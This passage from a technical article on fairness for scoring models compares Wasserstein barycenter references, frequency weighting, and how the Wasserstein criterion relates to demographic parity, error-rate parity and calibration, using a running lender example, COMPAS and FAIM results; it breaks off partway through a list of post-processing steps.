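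Jiang and colleagues tried correcting scores toward a barycenter and toward the pooled distribution, which they included because it is simpler to compute. On the Adult dataset, the pooled distribution did almost as well as the barycenter. The sum of the distances between all pairs of groups fell from 0.806 to 0.059 with the pooled distribution and to 0.042 with the barycenter.

### The median and the mean at each rank

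For scores, both barycenters have simple formulas. Written with quantile functions, the disparity is

$$D = \int_0^1 \sum_a p_a \, |Q_a(u) - Q_R(u)| \, du,$$

so an auditor can look for the best reference one rank at a time. At rank $u$, the task is to find the number $r$ that minimizes $\sum_a p_a |Q_a(u) - r|$. Raising $r$ slightly takes it further from every group whose score at that rank is $r$ or lower, and closer to every group whose score is higher. The sum therefore falls as long as the groups above $r$ hold more than half the population, and rises once the groups at or below $r$ do. The best $r$ is the weighted median. To find it, the auditor sorts the groups by their score at that rank and adds up their frequencies from the bottom until the total reaches one half.

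The W2 barycenter minimizes $\sum_a p_a (Q_a(u) - r)^2$ instead. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted mean:

$$r = \sum_a p_a Q_a(u).$$

For example, take three groups with 40%, 35% and 25% of the population and median scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The W1 barycenter has a median of 0.4, because the lowest group holds only 40% of the population and the lowest two hold 75%. The W2 barycenter has a median of 0.46. If the third group's median rose from 0.8 to 1, the W2 barycenter's median would rise to 0.51 and the W1 barycenter's would stay at 0.4.

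Carlier and colleagues prove that the medians at different ranks form a valid distribution, since they never fall as the rank rises. They also prove that an auditor can use thresholds instead of ranks, taking the weighted median of the groups' distribution functions at each score. Jiang and colleagues computed their barycenter with an iterative algorithm on binned scores, but sorting is enough for one-dimensional scores.

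Carlier and colleagues study Wasserstein medians mainly because they resist outliers. In an unbounded space, distributions that hold less than half the weight can change in any way without moving the median arbitrarily far. This is useful in one of their examples, which averages the daily attendance patterns of London underground stations, because a few odd stations shouldn't distort the typical pattern. It is less desirable with demographic groups, where the outlier may be a minority that the model scores badly and that has little effect on the reference.

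### When one group is a majority

With two groups of different sizes, the weighted median at every rank is the larger group's score. The W1 barycenter of the lender's groups is therefore group A's own distribution. Carlier and colleagues prove this for distributions in general, not only for scores on a line. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which says that going from A to B by way of $R$ is never shorter than going directly. Write $d$ for $W_1(S_A, S_B)$. When $p_A > p_B$,

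$$\begin{aligned} D &= p_B \big( W_1(S_A, R) + W_1(S_B, R) \big) + (p_A - p_B) \, W_1(S_A, R) \\ &\ge p_B \, d + (p_A - p_B) \, W_1(S_A, R). \end{aligned}$$

The last term is zero only if $R$ is group A's distribution, in which case $D = p_B \, d$. Any other reference gives a larger $D$.

The same holds with more groups. If one group, or several groups with the same distribution, make up more than half the population, that distribution is the only W1 barycenter and therefore the reference, regardless of how the other groups score.

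A lender that matches this reference leaves the majority's scores alone and adjusts only everyone else's. The majority's scores are the target only because moving the smaller group changes fewer decisions. The derivation gives no reason to think the majority's scores are fairer or more accurate than anyone else's.

If each group has exactly half the population, the W1 barycenter is not unique, because at each rank any number between the two groups' scores is a median. Group A's distribution, group B's distribution, the pooled distribution and the W2 barycenter then all give the minimum $D$, which is $d/2$. This applies to Feldman and colleagues' repair method whenever there are two groups, because the method gives all groups equal weight. In their test-score example, they chose the distribution halfway between men's and women's, but either group's own distribution would have had the same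 total distance.

Carlier and colleagues show that the barycenter is unique if no set of groups has frequencies that add up to exactly one half. Real frequencies will usually satisfy this condition, but the reference is still unstable when a set's total is close to one half. Suppose men make up 51% of applicants one year and 49% the next, while the scores within each group stay the same. The value of $D$ is $0.49\,d$ in both years, but the reference switches from the men's distribution to the women's. A lender that adjusts scores to match the reference would therefore change women's scores in the first year and men's in the second.

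### How much the reference changes the result

With two groups, $D$ depends only on the distance $d$ between them and their frequencies. For the W1 barycenter, the proof above gives

$$D = \min(p_1, p_2) \, d.$$

For the pooled distribution, substituting its definition gives $F_1 - F_P = p_2 (F_1 - F_2)$. Group 1 is therefore at distance $p_2 d$ from the pooled distribution, and by the same argument group 2 is at distance $p_1 d$. The disparity is

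$$D = p_1 \, p_2 \, d + p_2 \, p_1 \, d = 2 p_1 p_2 \, d.$$

The same formula holds for the W2 barycenter, because $Q_1 - Q_R = p_2 (Q_1 - Q_2)$. For the lender, the formulas give 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.075, as in the table.

The factor $2 p_1 p_2$ is the chance that two people drawn at random belong to different groups. With the pooled distribution as the reference, $D$ is therefore the average distance between their groups, where the distance is zero if they belong to the same group.

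The W2 barycenter gives a higher $D$ than the W1 barycenter because it avoids large movements by increasing the total movement. If the lender moved group B onto group A's distribution, the applicant with 0.3 would rise by 0.3, to 0.6. With the W2 barycenter, that applicant would rise only to 0.525, but everyone in group A would move down by 0.025 to 0.075. The average squared movement would be 0.0084 instead of 0.0113.

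With three or more groups, the pooled distribution and the W2 barycenter usually give different values of $D$, but neither value can be more than twice the one for the W1 barycenter. A group's distance to the pooled distribution is at most its average distance to the groups that make up the pool. Going by way of the W1 barycenter $M$ then limits each of those distances, so

$$\sum_a p_a W_1(S_a, P) \;\le\; \sum_a \sum_b p_a p_b \, W_1(S_a, S_b) \;\le\; 2 \sum_a p_a W_1(S_a, M).$$

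The same argument works for the W2 barycenter. A regulator that limits $D$ also has to name the reference, because a limit of 0.05 can be almost twice as strict with the pooled distribution as with the W1 barycenter.

### Small groups can disappear in the average

Suppose group B makes up 5% of the applicants instead of 25%, and the scores within each group stay the same. The gap in approval rates still averages 20 percentage points and is still 50 points at a threshold of 0.35. But $D$ falls from 0.05 to 0.01 with the W1 barycenter, and from 0.075 to 0.019 with the pooled distribution or the W2 barycenter. The lender's model would now satisfy a rule requiring $D$ below 0.02 with any of these three references.

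The problem gets worse as the minority gets smaller. Since the distance between two groups never exceeds 1, $D$ with the W1 barycenter can't exceed the minority's share of the population. If everyone in a 5% minority scored 0 and everyone else scored 1, the minority would get no loans at any threshold, and $D$ would be 0.05. The lender's original value was also 0.05, but it came from a much milder gap affecting a quarter of the applicants.

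The low frequency-weighted figure correctly reflects that equalizing a small group's scores changes few decisions. But people who worry about discrimination usually want to know how badly a group fares, regardless of its size. Combining attributes such as race, sex and age makes this problem more common, because each combination covers fewer people.

Several other measures avoid the problem:

| Measure | Group B is 25% | Group B is 5% |
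|---|---|---|
| $D$ with the W1 barycenter | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| $D$ with the pooled distribution | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Equal weights, W1 barycenter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest distance to the pooled distribution | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Distance between the two groups | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Weighting the groups equally is the smallest change to the criterion. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses equal weights when repairing input data so that all groups receive equal treatment, and contrasts this with the approach of Gordaliza and colleagues, who weighted the groups by their population shares.

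The drawback of equal weights is that the result depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. Suppose the auditor splits group A into two halves with the same score distribution. Each of the three groups now has a weight of one third, and the equal-weight result drops from 0.1 to 0.067, although nobody's score has changed. With frequency weights, the result stays at 0.05. If the halves had different score distributions, splitting group A could raise $D$ but never lower it, as long as the reference is the pooled distribution or the W1 barycenter. Frequency weights therefore prevent a company from diluting a disparity by subdividing the groups that do well.

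Fernandes Machado and colleagues report the largest distance between any group and the pooled distribution. In the example, this distance grows as group B becomes rarer, because the pooled distribution moves closer to group A. With several sensitive attributes, their package adds up the largest distance for each attribute.

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, require the distance between every pair of groups to stay below a tolerance that the user chooses, so they need no shared reference. A tolerance of 0.1 rules out the lender's model whether group B makes up 25% or 5% of the applicants. Group frequencies still weight the prediction error that the method tries to minimize, so they affect how far each group's scores move. With two groups and squared error, the scores of a 5% minority move 95% of the total distance by which the gap shrinks.

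A maximum depends only on the worst-off group or the most distant pair, so it doesn't change if a company halves every disparity except the largest. The sum of the distances over all pairs falls with every improvement, and Jiang and colleagues prefer it for comparing models because it needs no reference. But the sum also grows with the number of groups. Before any correction, it was 0.806 for the four groups in the Adult dataset and 7.649, about nine times as large, for eight groups in a dataset on crime in US communities. Adult has 6 pairs of groups and the crime dataset has 28, so the average distance per pair was 0.13 in Adult and 0.27 in the crime data, about twice as large.

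An auditor can avoid most of these problems by publishing each group's frequency and distance alongside $D$. For the lender with a 5% minority, the auditor would report group B's frequency of 5% and distance of 0.2 as well as the $D$ of 0.01.

### A mistaken claim about the tightest bound

Jiang and colleagues also give a second argument for the W1 barycenter. They want to limit the sum of the distances over all pairs of groups, which is hard to optimize directly. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two groups is at most the sum of their distances to any reference. Each of $K$ groups appears in $K - 1$ pairs, so

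$$\sum_{a < b} W_1(S_a, S_b) \;\le\; (K - 1) \sum_a W_1(S_a, R).$$

(Their version counts each pair twice, which doubles both sides.) They state that this bound is tightest when $R$ is the barycenter they defined earlier.

That barycenter minimizes the sum weighted by group frequency, but the right-hand side of the inequality has no frequencies in it. The claim holds when all groups are the same size. It also holds for any two groups, because the distances then add up to $d$ for every reference between them. It can fail with three groups of different sizes. Suppose everyone in the first group scores 0, everyone in the second 0.5 and everyone in the third 0.6, and the groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the population. The distances between the groups are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2.

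| Reference | $D$ | Unweighted sum of distances | Bound on the pairwise sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted W1 barycenter (everyone at 0) | 0.22 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| W2 barycenter (everyone at 0.22) | 0.264 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Pooled distribution | 0.272 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| Equal-weight W1 barycenter (everyone at 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The frequency-weighted barycenter has the smallest $D$ by definition, but it gives the loosest bound of the four. The equal-weight barycenter, which is the "median" distribution of Feldman and colleagues, gives the tightest. Its bound of 1.2 equals the true pairwise sum. The two are always equal with three groups because, at each rank, the distances to the middle score add up to the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the three pairwise distances add up to twice that gap.

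The error doesn't affect the main result, that the frequency-weighted barycenter minimizes the expected number of changed decisions. But it matters for anyone who wants to reduce pairwise disparity and for the paper's own training method, whose penalty adds up the distances to the barycenter without frequency weights. The equal-weight barycenter is the reference that minimizes such a sum.

A weighted version of the claim does hold. If we draw two people at random with replacement, the average distance between their groups' score distributions is at most $2D$, as the inequality for the pooled distribution showed. This bound holds for any reference, and the frequency-weighted W1 barycenter minimizes it. In the example, the average distance is 0.272 and the bound is 0.44.

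### Frequency weights in a measure of dependence

Frequency weights also appear in work that starts from a different question: how strongly do a model's decisions depend on group membership? Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, answer it with the Wasserstein dependency measure. For two variables $U$ and $V$, this measure is

$$I_W(U, V) = W_1\big( p(U, V), \; p(U)\,p(V) \big).$$

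The first distribution describes how the two variables occur together, and the second how they would occur together if they were independent but kept the same individual distributions. Mutual information, a more familiar measure of dependence, compares the same two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Leteno and colleagues avoid it because it is hard to estimate and sensitive to small changes in the data.

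They represent each label as a list of zeros with a single one, so all pairs of different labels are equally far apart. With ordinary straight-line distance, that distance is $\sqrt{2}$. For a yes-or-no decision $\hat{Y}$ and a group $G$, their result becomes

$$I_W(\hat{Y}, G) = \sqrt{2} \sum_a p_a \, \big| P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = a) - P(\hat{Y} = 1) \big|.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the average gap between a group's approval rate and the overall rate, weighted by group frequency. The weights come from the joint distribution, so nobody has to choose them. A group with 5% of the people has 5% of the probability mass to move.

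The proof starts from the fact that each group has the same total probability in both distributions, so probability can be moved only within groups, by changing decisions from yes to no or the reverse. Changing someone's group instead would move probability at least as far, so no other plan has a smaller total distance. Within a group, the probability that has to move is the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate.

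At a threshold of 0.5, the original lender approves 50% of group A, 25% of group B and 43.75% of all applicants. The group rates differ from the overall rate by 6.25 and 18.75 percentage points, with a weighted average of 9.4 points. Averaging this weighted average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 0.075, which is $D$ with the pooled distribution as the reference.

The link extends from decisions to scores. Suppose the dependency measure counts moving a score as the distance moved, and changing a person's group as at least 1, the full length of the scale. Changing groups then never gives a smaller total than moving scores, so the dependency measure between scores and groups is exactly $D$ with the pooled distribution. This justifies the pooled distribution without counting changed decisions, because it is the distribution every group's scores would have if scores and groups were independent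 and the overall distribution stayed the same.

Leteno and colleagues prove a similar identity for equal opportunity, which compares each group's rate of correct predictions with the overall rate among people who have the same true outcome. The weights are the groups' shares of those people, so a group with few recorded good outcomes gets little weight, even if it makes up a large part of the population.

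## How the criterion differs from demographic parity, error-rate parity and calibration

Most of the comparisons below involve two groups and use the distance $W_1$ between them. As shown earlier, if the reference is the pooled distribution or one of the barycenters, $D$ equals this distance times a factor that depends only on the group frequencies.

### Demographic parity at one threshold

Suppose the lender also has applicants from a group C, with scores of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Groups A and C both average 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves half of each. An auditor who checked only averages and approval rates would find no disparity. But $W_1$ between the two groups is 0.17, because group A's scores are much more spread out. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.42, it would approve everyone in group C, and if it raised the threshold to 0.58, it would approve nobody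 in group C. In both cases it would still approve half of group A.

The Wasserstein criterion becomes demographic parity when an auditor applies it to decisions instead of scores. Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, prove that for yes-or-no results the Wasserstein measure equals the gap in positive rates. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, changing a decision moves it by 1, so the Wasserstein distance is the share of decisions that must change. For the lender's groups A and B at a threshold of 0.5, the distance is 0.25 between their decisions and 0.2 between their scores.

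A small $W_1$ doesn't guarantee demographic parity either, as the earlier example of two groups scoring 0.50 and 0.51 showed. A large gap with a small $W_1$ can occur only if many people have nearly the same score. If one group's scores have a density that never exceeds $M$, so that an interval of width $w$ contains at most a share $Mw$ of the group, the square-root bound mentioned earlier applies at every threshold:

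$$\text{gap in approval rates} \le \sqrt{2 M \, W_1}.$$

To see why, suppose group B has this density and $F_A(t)$ exceeds $F_B(t)$ by $g$ at threshold $t$. As the threshold rises from $t$, $F_A$ can't fall, and $F_B$ can rise by at most $M$ per unit of score, so the threshold must rise by at least $g/M$ before the difference reaches zero. The area between the two functions is therefore at least that of a triangle with height $g$ and base $g/M$. Since $W_1$ is the whole area, $W_1 \geq g^2/(2M)$, which rearranges to the bound. If $F_B(t)$ is larger, the same argument works with a falling threshold.

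Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have $M = 1$, so a $W_1$ of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points. A second group reaches that limit if it has the same scores, except that everyone who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 scores 0.5. The distance is then 0.02, and a lender that approves scores above 0.5 approves 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points at every threshold would require a $W_1$ of 0.00125 or less.

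Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, note that the bound is usually loose in probability theory. They also extend it to unbounded densities, which is useful for models of rare outcomes because these may give a large share of people scores close to 0. If the density near 0 grows like $1/\sqrt{s}$, the largest gap is at most a constant times the cube root of $W_1$, which is a weaker guarantee than the square-root bound when $W_1$ is small.

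Some condition like this is necessary. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (Pagès and Panloup, 2026) gives a counterexample in which everyone in one group has the value 0.5, while half of the other group has 0.5 and the rest have a slightly higher value. As the higher value approaches 0.5, $W_1$ shrinks to zero, but the difference between the groups' shares above 0.5 remains 50 percentage points.

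Ye and colleagues give limits on the largest gap that don't require the scores to have a density. If the largest gap holds over thresholds of total width $w$, those thresholds alone contribute $w$ times the gap to $W_1$, so the gap is at most $W_1/w$. It is also at least $W_1$ divided by the range of the scores. For the groups at 0.50 and 0.51, both limits equal the exact gap, 1. For the lender's groups A and B, the limits are 0.29 and 2, and the true largest gap is 0.5. The paper describes $W_1$ and the largest gap as within a constant factor of each other, but this factor depends on the scores and can be very large. A lender that already knows its threshold is better off measuring the gap there.

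### Error-rate parity

$W_1$ ignores outcomes, so it can be zero for a model that makes very different errors in different groups. Suppose urban and rural applicants have the same four scores, each equally common, but different outcomes:

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | defaults | repays | repays | repays |
| Rural | defaults | defaults | defaults | repays |

Because both groups have the same score distribution, $W_1$ is 0 and the lender approves half of each group at a threshold of 0.5. Among applicants who would repay, it approves two thirds of the urban group and all of the rural group. Among those who would default, it approves none of the urban group and a third of the rural group. The model underrates urban applicants and overrates rural ones, and no measure based only on scores and group membership can detect this.

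The reverse happens with a perfect predictor, which gives 1 to everyone who will repay and 0 to everyone who won't. Its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in both groups, at any threshold below 1. But 75% of urban applicants repay and 25% of rural applicants do, so half of one group's scores would have to move the full distance between 0 and 1 to match the other group's, which makes $W_1$ equal to 0.5.

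A formula connects the two criteria. Let $b_a$ be group $a$'s base rate, the share of the group with the predicted outcome. If equalized odds holds at every threshold, repayers have the same score distribution in both groups, and so do defaulters. Call their distribution functions $F_+$ and $F_-$. Each group is then a mixture of the same two distributions:

$$F_a(t) = b_a F_+(t) + (1 - b_a) F_-(t).$$

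Subtracting one group's function from the other's gives $(b_A - b_B)(F_+ - F_-)$, and the area formula for $W_1$ turns this into

$$W_1(S_A, S_B) = |b_A - b_B| \; W_1(S_+, S_-),$$

where $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the score distributions of repayers and defaulters. The last factor measures how far apart the model places repayers and defaulters. If the lender keeps equalized odds and improves the model so that this factor rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $W_1$ between urban and rural applicants rises from 0.1 to 0.3. When base rates differ, both criteria can hold at every threshold only if repayers and defaulters have identical score distributions, which makes the scores useless for telling them apart.

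Useless scores meet the criterion easily. If the lender gives everyone a score of 0.5, $W_1$ is 0 and the error rates also match, because every threshold approves either everyone or nobody. Drawing each person's score at random from one distribution has the same result. $D$ doesn't measure accuracy, so an auditor has to report accuracy separately.

### Calibration

When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, because a share $s$ of the people with each score $s$ have the outcome. As explained earlier, $W_1$ is never smaller than the gap between the groups' average scores. Calibrated scores therefore satisfy

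$$W_1(S_A, S_B) \ge |b_A - b_B|.$$

If the lender's original scores are calibrated, 50% of group A and 30% of group B repay. No calibrated scores for these applicants can have a $W_1$ below 0.2. Three very different models reach that minimum:

| Model | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group base rate for everyone | all 0.5 | all 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The lender's model | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2 |
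| Perfect predictor | half at 0, half at 1 | 70% at 0, 30% at 1 | 0.2 |

To reduce $W_1$ further, the lender has to give up some calibration. For example, if it moves group B's scores onto group A's distribution, group B's average score rises to 0.5, but only 30% of the group repays. The scores overstate group B's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points on average. The lender could instead split the error between the groups, but the errors in the two averages must add up to at least 20 percentage points for $W_1$ to reach zero.

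When base rates are equal, calibration and the Wasserstein criterion no longer conflict, but they are still not equivalent. Suppose half of each group repays. The model gives everyone in one group a score of 0.5 and predicts the other group perfectly, so half of that group scores 0 and half scores 1. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the $W_1$ distance between the two groups' score distributions is 0.5.

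### Two impossibility theorems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the best-known result about conflicts between fairness criteria. In their model, each person has a set of features, and the features determine the probability of the outcome. A scoring rule sorts people into bins by their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives every bin a score. The theorem concerns three conditions for two groups:

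- **Calibration within groups:** for each group and each bin, the expected share of people with the outcome equals the bin's score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring rule can satisfy all three only if the features allow perfect prediction, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, or the two groups have equal base rates.

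Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. A second theorem in the paper shows that if the three conditions hold to within an error $\varepsilon$, the situation must be within $f(\varepsilon)$ of perfect prediction or equal base rates, where $f$ is continuous and approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, give a short proof of the exact theorem. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so $(1 - b_a)x + b_a y = b_a$. Rearranged, this becomes

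$$x = \frac{b_a}{1 - b_a} (1 - y).$$

For the lender, the equation is $x = 1 - y$ in group A and $x = \tfrac{3}{7}(1 - y)$ in group B. The same $x$ and $y$ satisfy both only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. The lender's calibrated scores are far from perfect, so they must violate at least one balance condition, and they violate both. People who repay have an average score of 0.60 in group A and 0.42 in group B, while people who default average 0.40 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

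Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result about decisions at a single threshold. It replaces calibration with predictive parity, which holds when the people above the threshold are equally likely to have the outcome in every group. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate $b$, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR):

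$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1 - b} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, they can't have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates, unless everyone above the threshold has the outcome, which makes the false-positive rate zero in both groups.

Chouldechova applied the result to 6,150 defendants in Broward County with COMPAS scores from 1 to 10, of whom 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity for high-risk cutoffs of 4 or more, but its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal false-negative rates would require the false-positive rate to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white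 defendants. Under the same equation, ProPublica's published error rates and these base rates imply a PPV of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, a small difference compared with the gaps in error rates.

Strong demographic parity is even harder to combine with calibration. When base rates differ, a perfect predictor can satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but its $W_1$ still equals the difference in base rates.

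### Comparing scores within each outcome

An auditor who cares about error rates but doesn't know the threshold can calculate $W_1$ separately for people with each outcome. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, developed a general criterion of this kind, which they call Distributional Parity. It requires the following average gap to be zero:

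$$U_{\gamma} = E_{t \sim \text{uniform}[0,1]} \, |\gamma_A(t) - \gamma_B(t)|.$$

The rate $\gamma_a(t)$ can be group $a$'s approval rate, true-positive rate or false-positive rate at threshold $t$. With approval rates, $U_\gamma$ is the ordinary $W_1$ distance between the groups' score distributions. With true-positive rates, it is the $W_1$ distance between the score distributions of the groups' repayers, because the true-positive rate is the share of repayers who score above $t$. With false-positive rates, it is the same distance for defaulters.

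For the urban and rural applicants, the ordinary distance is zero. Urban repayers score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the only rural repayer scores 0.8, so the distance between repayers is 0.2, as is the distance between defaulters. For a perfect predictor, both outcome-specific distances are zero, but the ordinary distance is 0.5.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reduce these distances with geometric repair, which moves each score a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the score at the same rank in the W2 barycenter. The groups have identical score distributions at $\lambda = 1$, and half of the original $W_1$ remains at $\lambda = 0.5$.

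Full repair can overshoot and reverse the gap in true-positive rates, so the gap doesn't always shrink steadily as $\lambda$ increases. But the paper proves that the average gap is a convex function of $\lambda$, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Repair moves every score along a straight line and keeps everyone's rank within their group, so the score difference between equally ranked repayers from different groups changes linearly with $\lambda$. The absolute value of that difference is therefore convex, and so is its average over all ranks. A developer can find the best $\lambda$ with a one-dimensional search. The search needs data on outcomes, but the adjustment itself uses only a person's score and group.

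The paper tested geometric repair on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model was a logistic regression for comparing racial groups and a support vector machine for comparing women and men. The table shows the average and largest gaps in true-positive rates. AUC, a measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner.

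| Adjustment | Race: average gap | Race: largest gap | Race: AUC | Sex: average gap | Sex: largest gap | Sex: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.430 | 0.834 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.884 |
| Full parity (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.800 | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.878 |
| Repaired inputs (Feldman and colleagues) | 0.042 | 0.106 | 0.810 | 0.014 | 0.080 | 0.769 |
| Geometric repair, best $\lambda$ | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.816 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.882 |

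For race, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.73. Full parity, which matches the score distributions completely, also removed most of the average gap, but its largest gap was almost twice as big as with the best $\lambda$. For sex, full parity barely reduced the gap in true-positive rates. On the paper's combined measure of both error rates, full parity raised the disparity between women and men from 0.035 to 0.047, while geometric repair lowered it only slightly, to 0.032. Eliminating $W_1$ between groups can therefore help or harm error-rate parity, depending on the data and the model.

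When two groups are equally large, full repair changes scores by the smallest average amount of any adjustment that gives the groups identical distributions. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues state this as a general result, but it doesn't always hold when the group sizes differ. Their full repair uses the W2 barycenter, which changes scores in the lender's groups A and B by an average of 0.075, compared with 0.05 for the W1 barycenter. The convexity result doesn't depend on this claim.

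### Compromises between calibration and balance

Zehlike and colleagues propose a way to trade off the three conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Their method, FAIM, adjusts a trained model in four steps:

1. To achieve calibration, it replaces each score in a group with the share of people in that group who had this score and turned out to have the outcome.
2. To achieve balance for the negative class, it takes the scores of people without the outcome and moves each group's distribution to their common W2 barycenter.
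3. To achieve balance for the positive class, it does the same for people with the outcome.
4. For each group, it combines the three resulting distributions into another W2 barycenter, using weights that the user chooses, and moves the group's original scores onto it.

The weights add up to 1. FAIM uses Wasserstein distances but does not aim for strong demographic parity, which requires equal score distributions across whole groups.

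The paper's first test of FAIM used 100,000 simulated loan applicants in two groups of about equal size. The simulated model's scores were too high for one group and too low for the other. A false positive here is an applicant who gets a loan offer but isn't creditworthy.

| Setting | False-positive rate, overrated group | False-positive rate, underrated group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.9% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
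| Calibration only | 56.0% | 3.2% | 88.5% |
| Balance for the negative class only | 39.2% | 1.6% | 87.9% |
| Balance for the positive class only | 91.8% | 7.4% | 86.5% |
| Equal weights | 56.0% | 5.7% | 88.3% |

With equal weights, the share of creditworthy people in the underrated group who were refused fell from 99% to 45%. Accuracy also rose because the original scores were badly miscalibrated, so reducing these refusals did not yet require giving up accuracy. Improving both would be harder with a model that is already well calibrated.

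The third row is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to the paper, full balance for the negative class should give both groups the same false positive rate, but the rates are still 39.2% and 1.6%. A user of FAIM should check the error rates after the adjustment instead of relying on the weights.

On COMPAS, FAIM changed very little. A score of 5 or more counted as high risk in the results by sex, and only defendants who scored exactly 5 changed category. Among them, 49.5% of the men and 38.7% of the women reoffended. With all the weight on calibration, FAIM moved these women to low risk and left these men at high risk, which raised accuracy for the women from 38.7% to 61.3%. The other settings moved both sexes to low risk, and accuracy for these men rose only from 49.5% to 50.5%. Zehlike and colleagues liken the model's predictions to random guessing and recommend abandoning it,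 since trying to make it fair seems futile to them.

Their last test used 62,461 products from the fashion retailer Zalando, with high-visibility and low-visibility brands as the two groups. The original ranking scores missed 76.2% of relevant products from high-visibility brands and 98.8% of those from low-visibility brands. Calibration alone cut these rates to 39.6% and 81.4%, but widened the gap between the groups from 23 to 42 percentage points. Balance for the positive class narrowed the gap to 9 points, with miss rates of 80.4% and 89.6%. Both groups did worse than under calibration, and high-visibility brands also did slightly worse than with the original scores.

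No formula can determine the weights. For large loans with little collateral, Zehlike and colleagues put more weight on equalizing how often the lender wrongly approves people who will default, since a default could ruin the borrower. For small or well-secured loans, they consider wrongful refusals the greater harm and suggest, as an example, a weight of 0.5 on calibration, 0.35 on equal treatment of people who would repay and 0.15 on equal treatment of people who would default.

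### When equal score distributions are the right aim

The case for equal outputs is strongest in allocating opportunities. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues accept it as a central goal in some settings but call it "neither feasible nor desirable" in many others. One of their examples is medical testing for conditions much more common in one group. If a hospital equalized the two groups' risk scores, doctors would underestimate the risk in that group or overestimate it in the other.

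Both arguments against parity assume that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, an assumption Oneto and Chiappa question. In one of their examples, a developer wants to predict who is carrying contraband, but the data record only whom the police searched. If officers searched minorities on weaker suspicion than white people, a perfect predictor of the records would repeat the discrimination and still satisfy predictive parity. Requiring equal score distributions would at least prevent the model from rating minorities as more suspicious overall.

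But requiring equal distributions also removes differences that may be legitimate. In another of Oneto and Chiappa's examples, applicants' sex affects a university's admission decisions in three ways: directly, through their qualifications, and through the departments they apply to. The university might consider the effect through qualifications fair and the direct effect unfair. The effect through department choice is harder to judge, because social pressure may discourage women from applying to certain departments. Strong demographic parity eliminates the combined effect of all three, whereas error-rate parity can leave all three in place.

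Oneto and Chiappa therefore prefer to model how the data arose and remove only the unfair influences. This requires a correct causal model, and the data alone may not show which influences are unfair. The lender's repayment base rates of 50% and 30%, for example, are consistent with either of two explanations. If group B repays less often because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, treating the difference in repayment as a fact about the applicants would extend the original unfairness. If the cause is a difference in income that the lender is entitled to consider, equal score distributions would hide a real difference in risk.

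## Adjusting scores after training so that groups match the reference

A lender can give every group the same score distribution by adjusting its model's scores instead of retraining the model. Machine learning researchers call this post-processing. It needs only each person's score and group, so it also works on a model the lender bought and can't inspect.

### The rank-matching rule

*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes the preparation in three steps: estimate each group's score distribution, choose a common distribution close to all of them, and find the cheapest transport map from each group to it. For scores on a line, the last step requires no search, because pairing equal ranks is always among the cheapest plans. Once the lender has chosen a reference $R$, it processes each applicant as follows:

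1. Take the model's score $s$ for an applicant in group $a$.
2. Find the applicant's rank, which is the share of group $a$ with a score of at most $s$.
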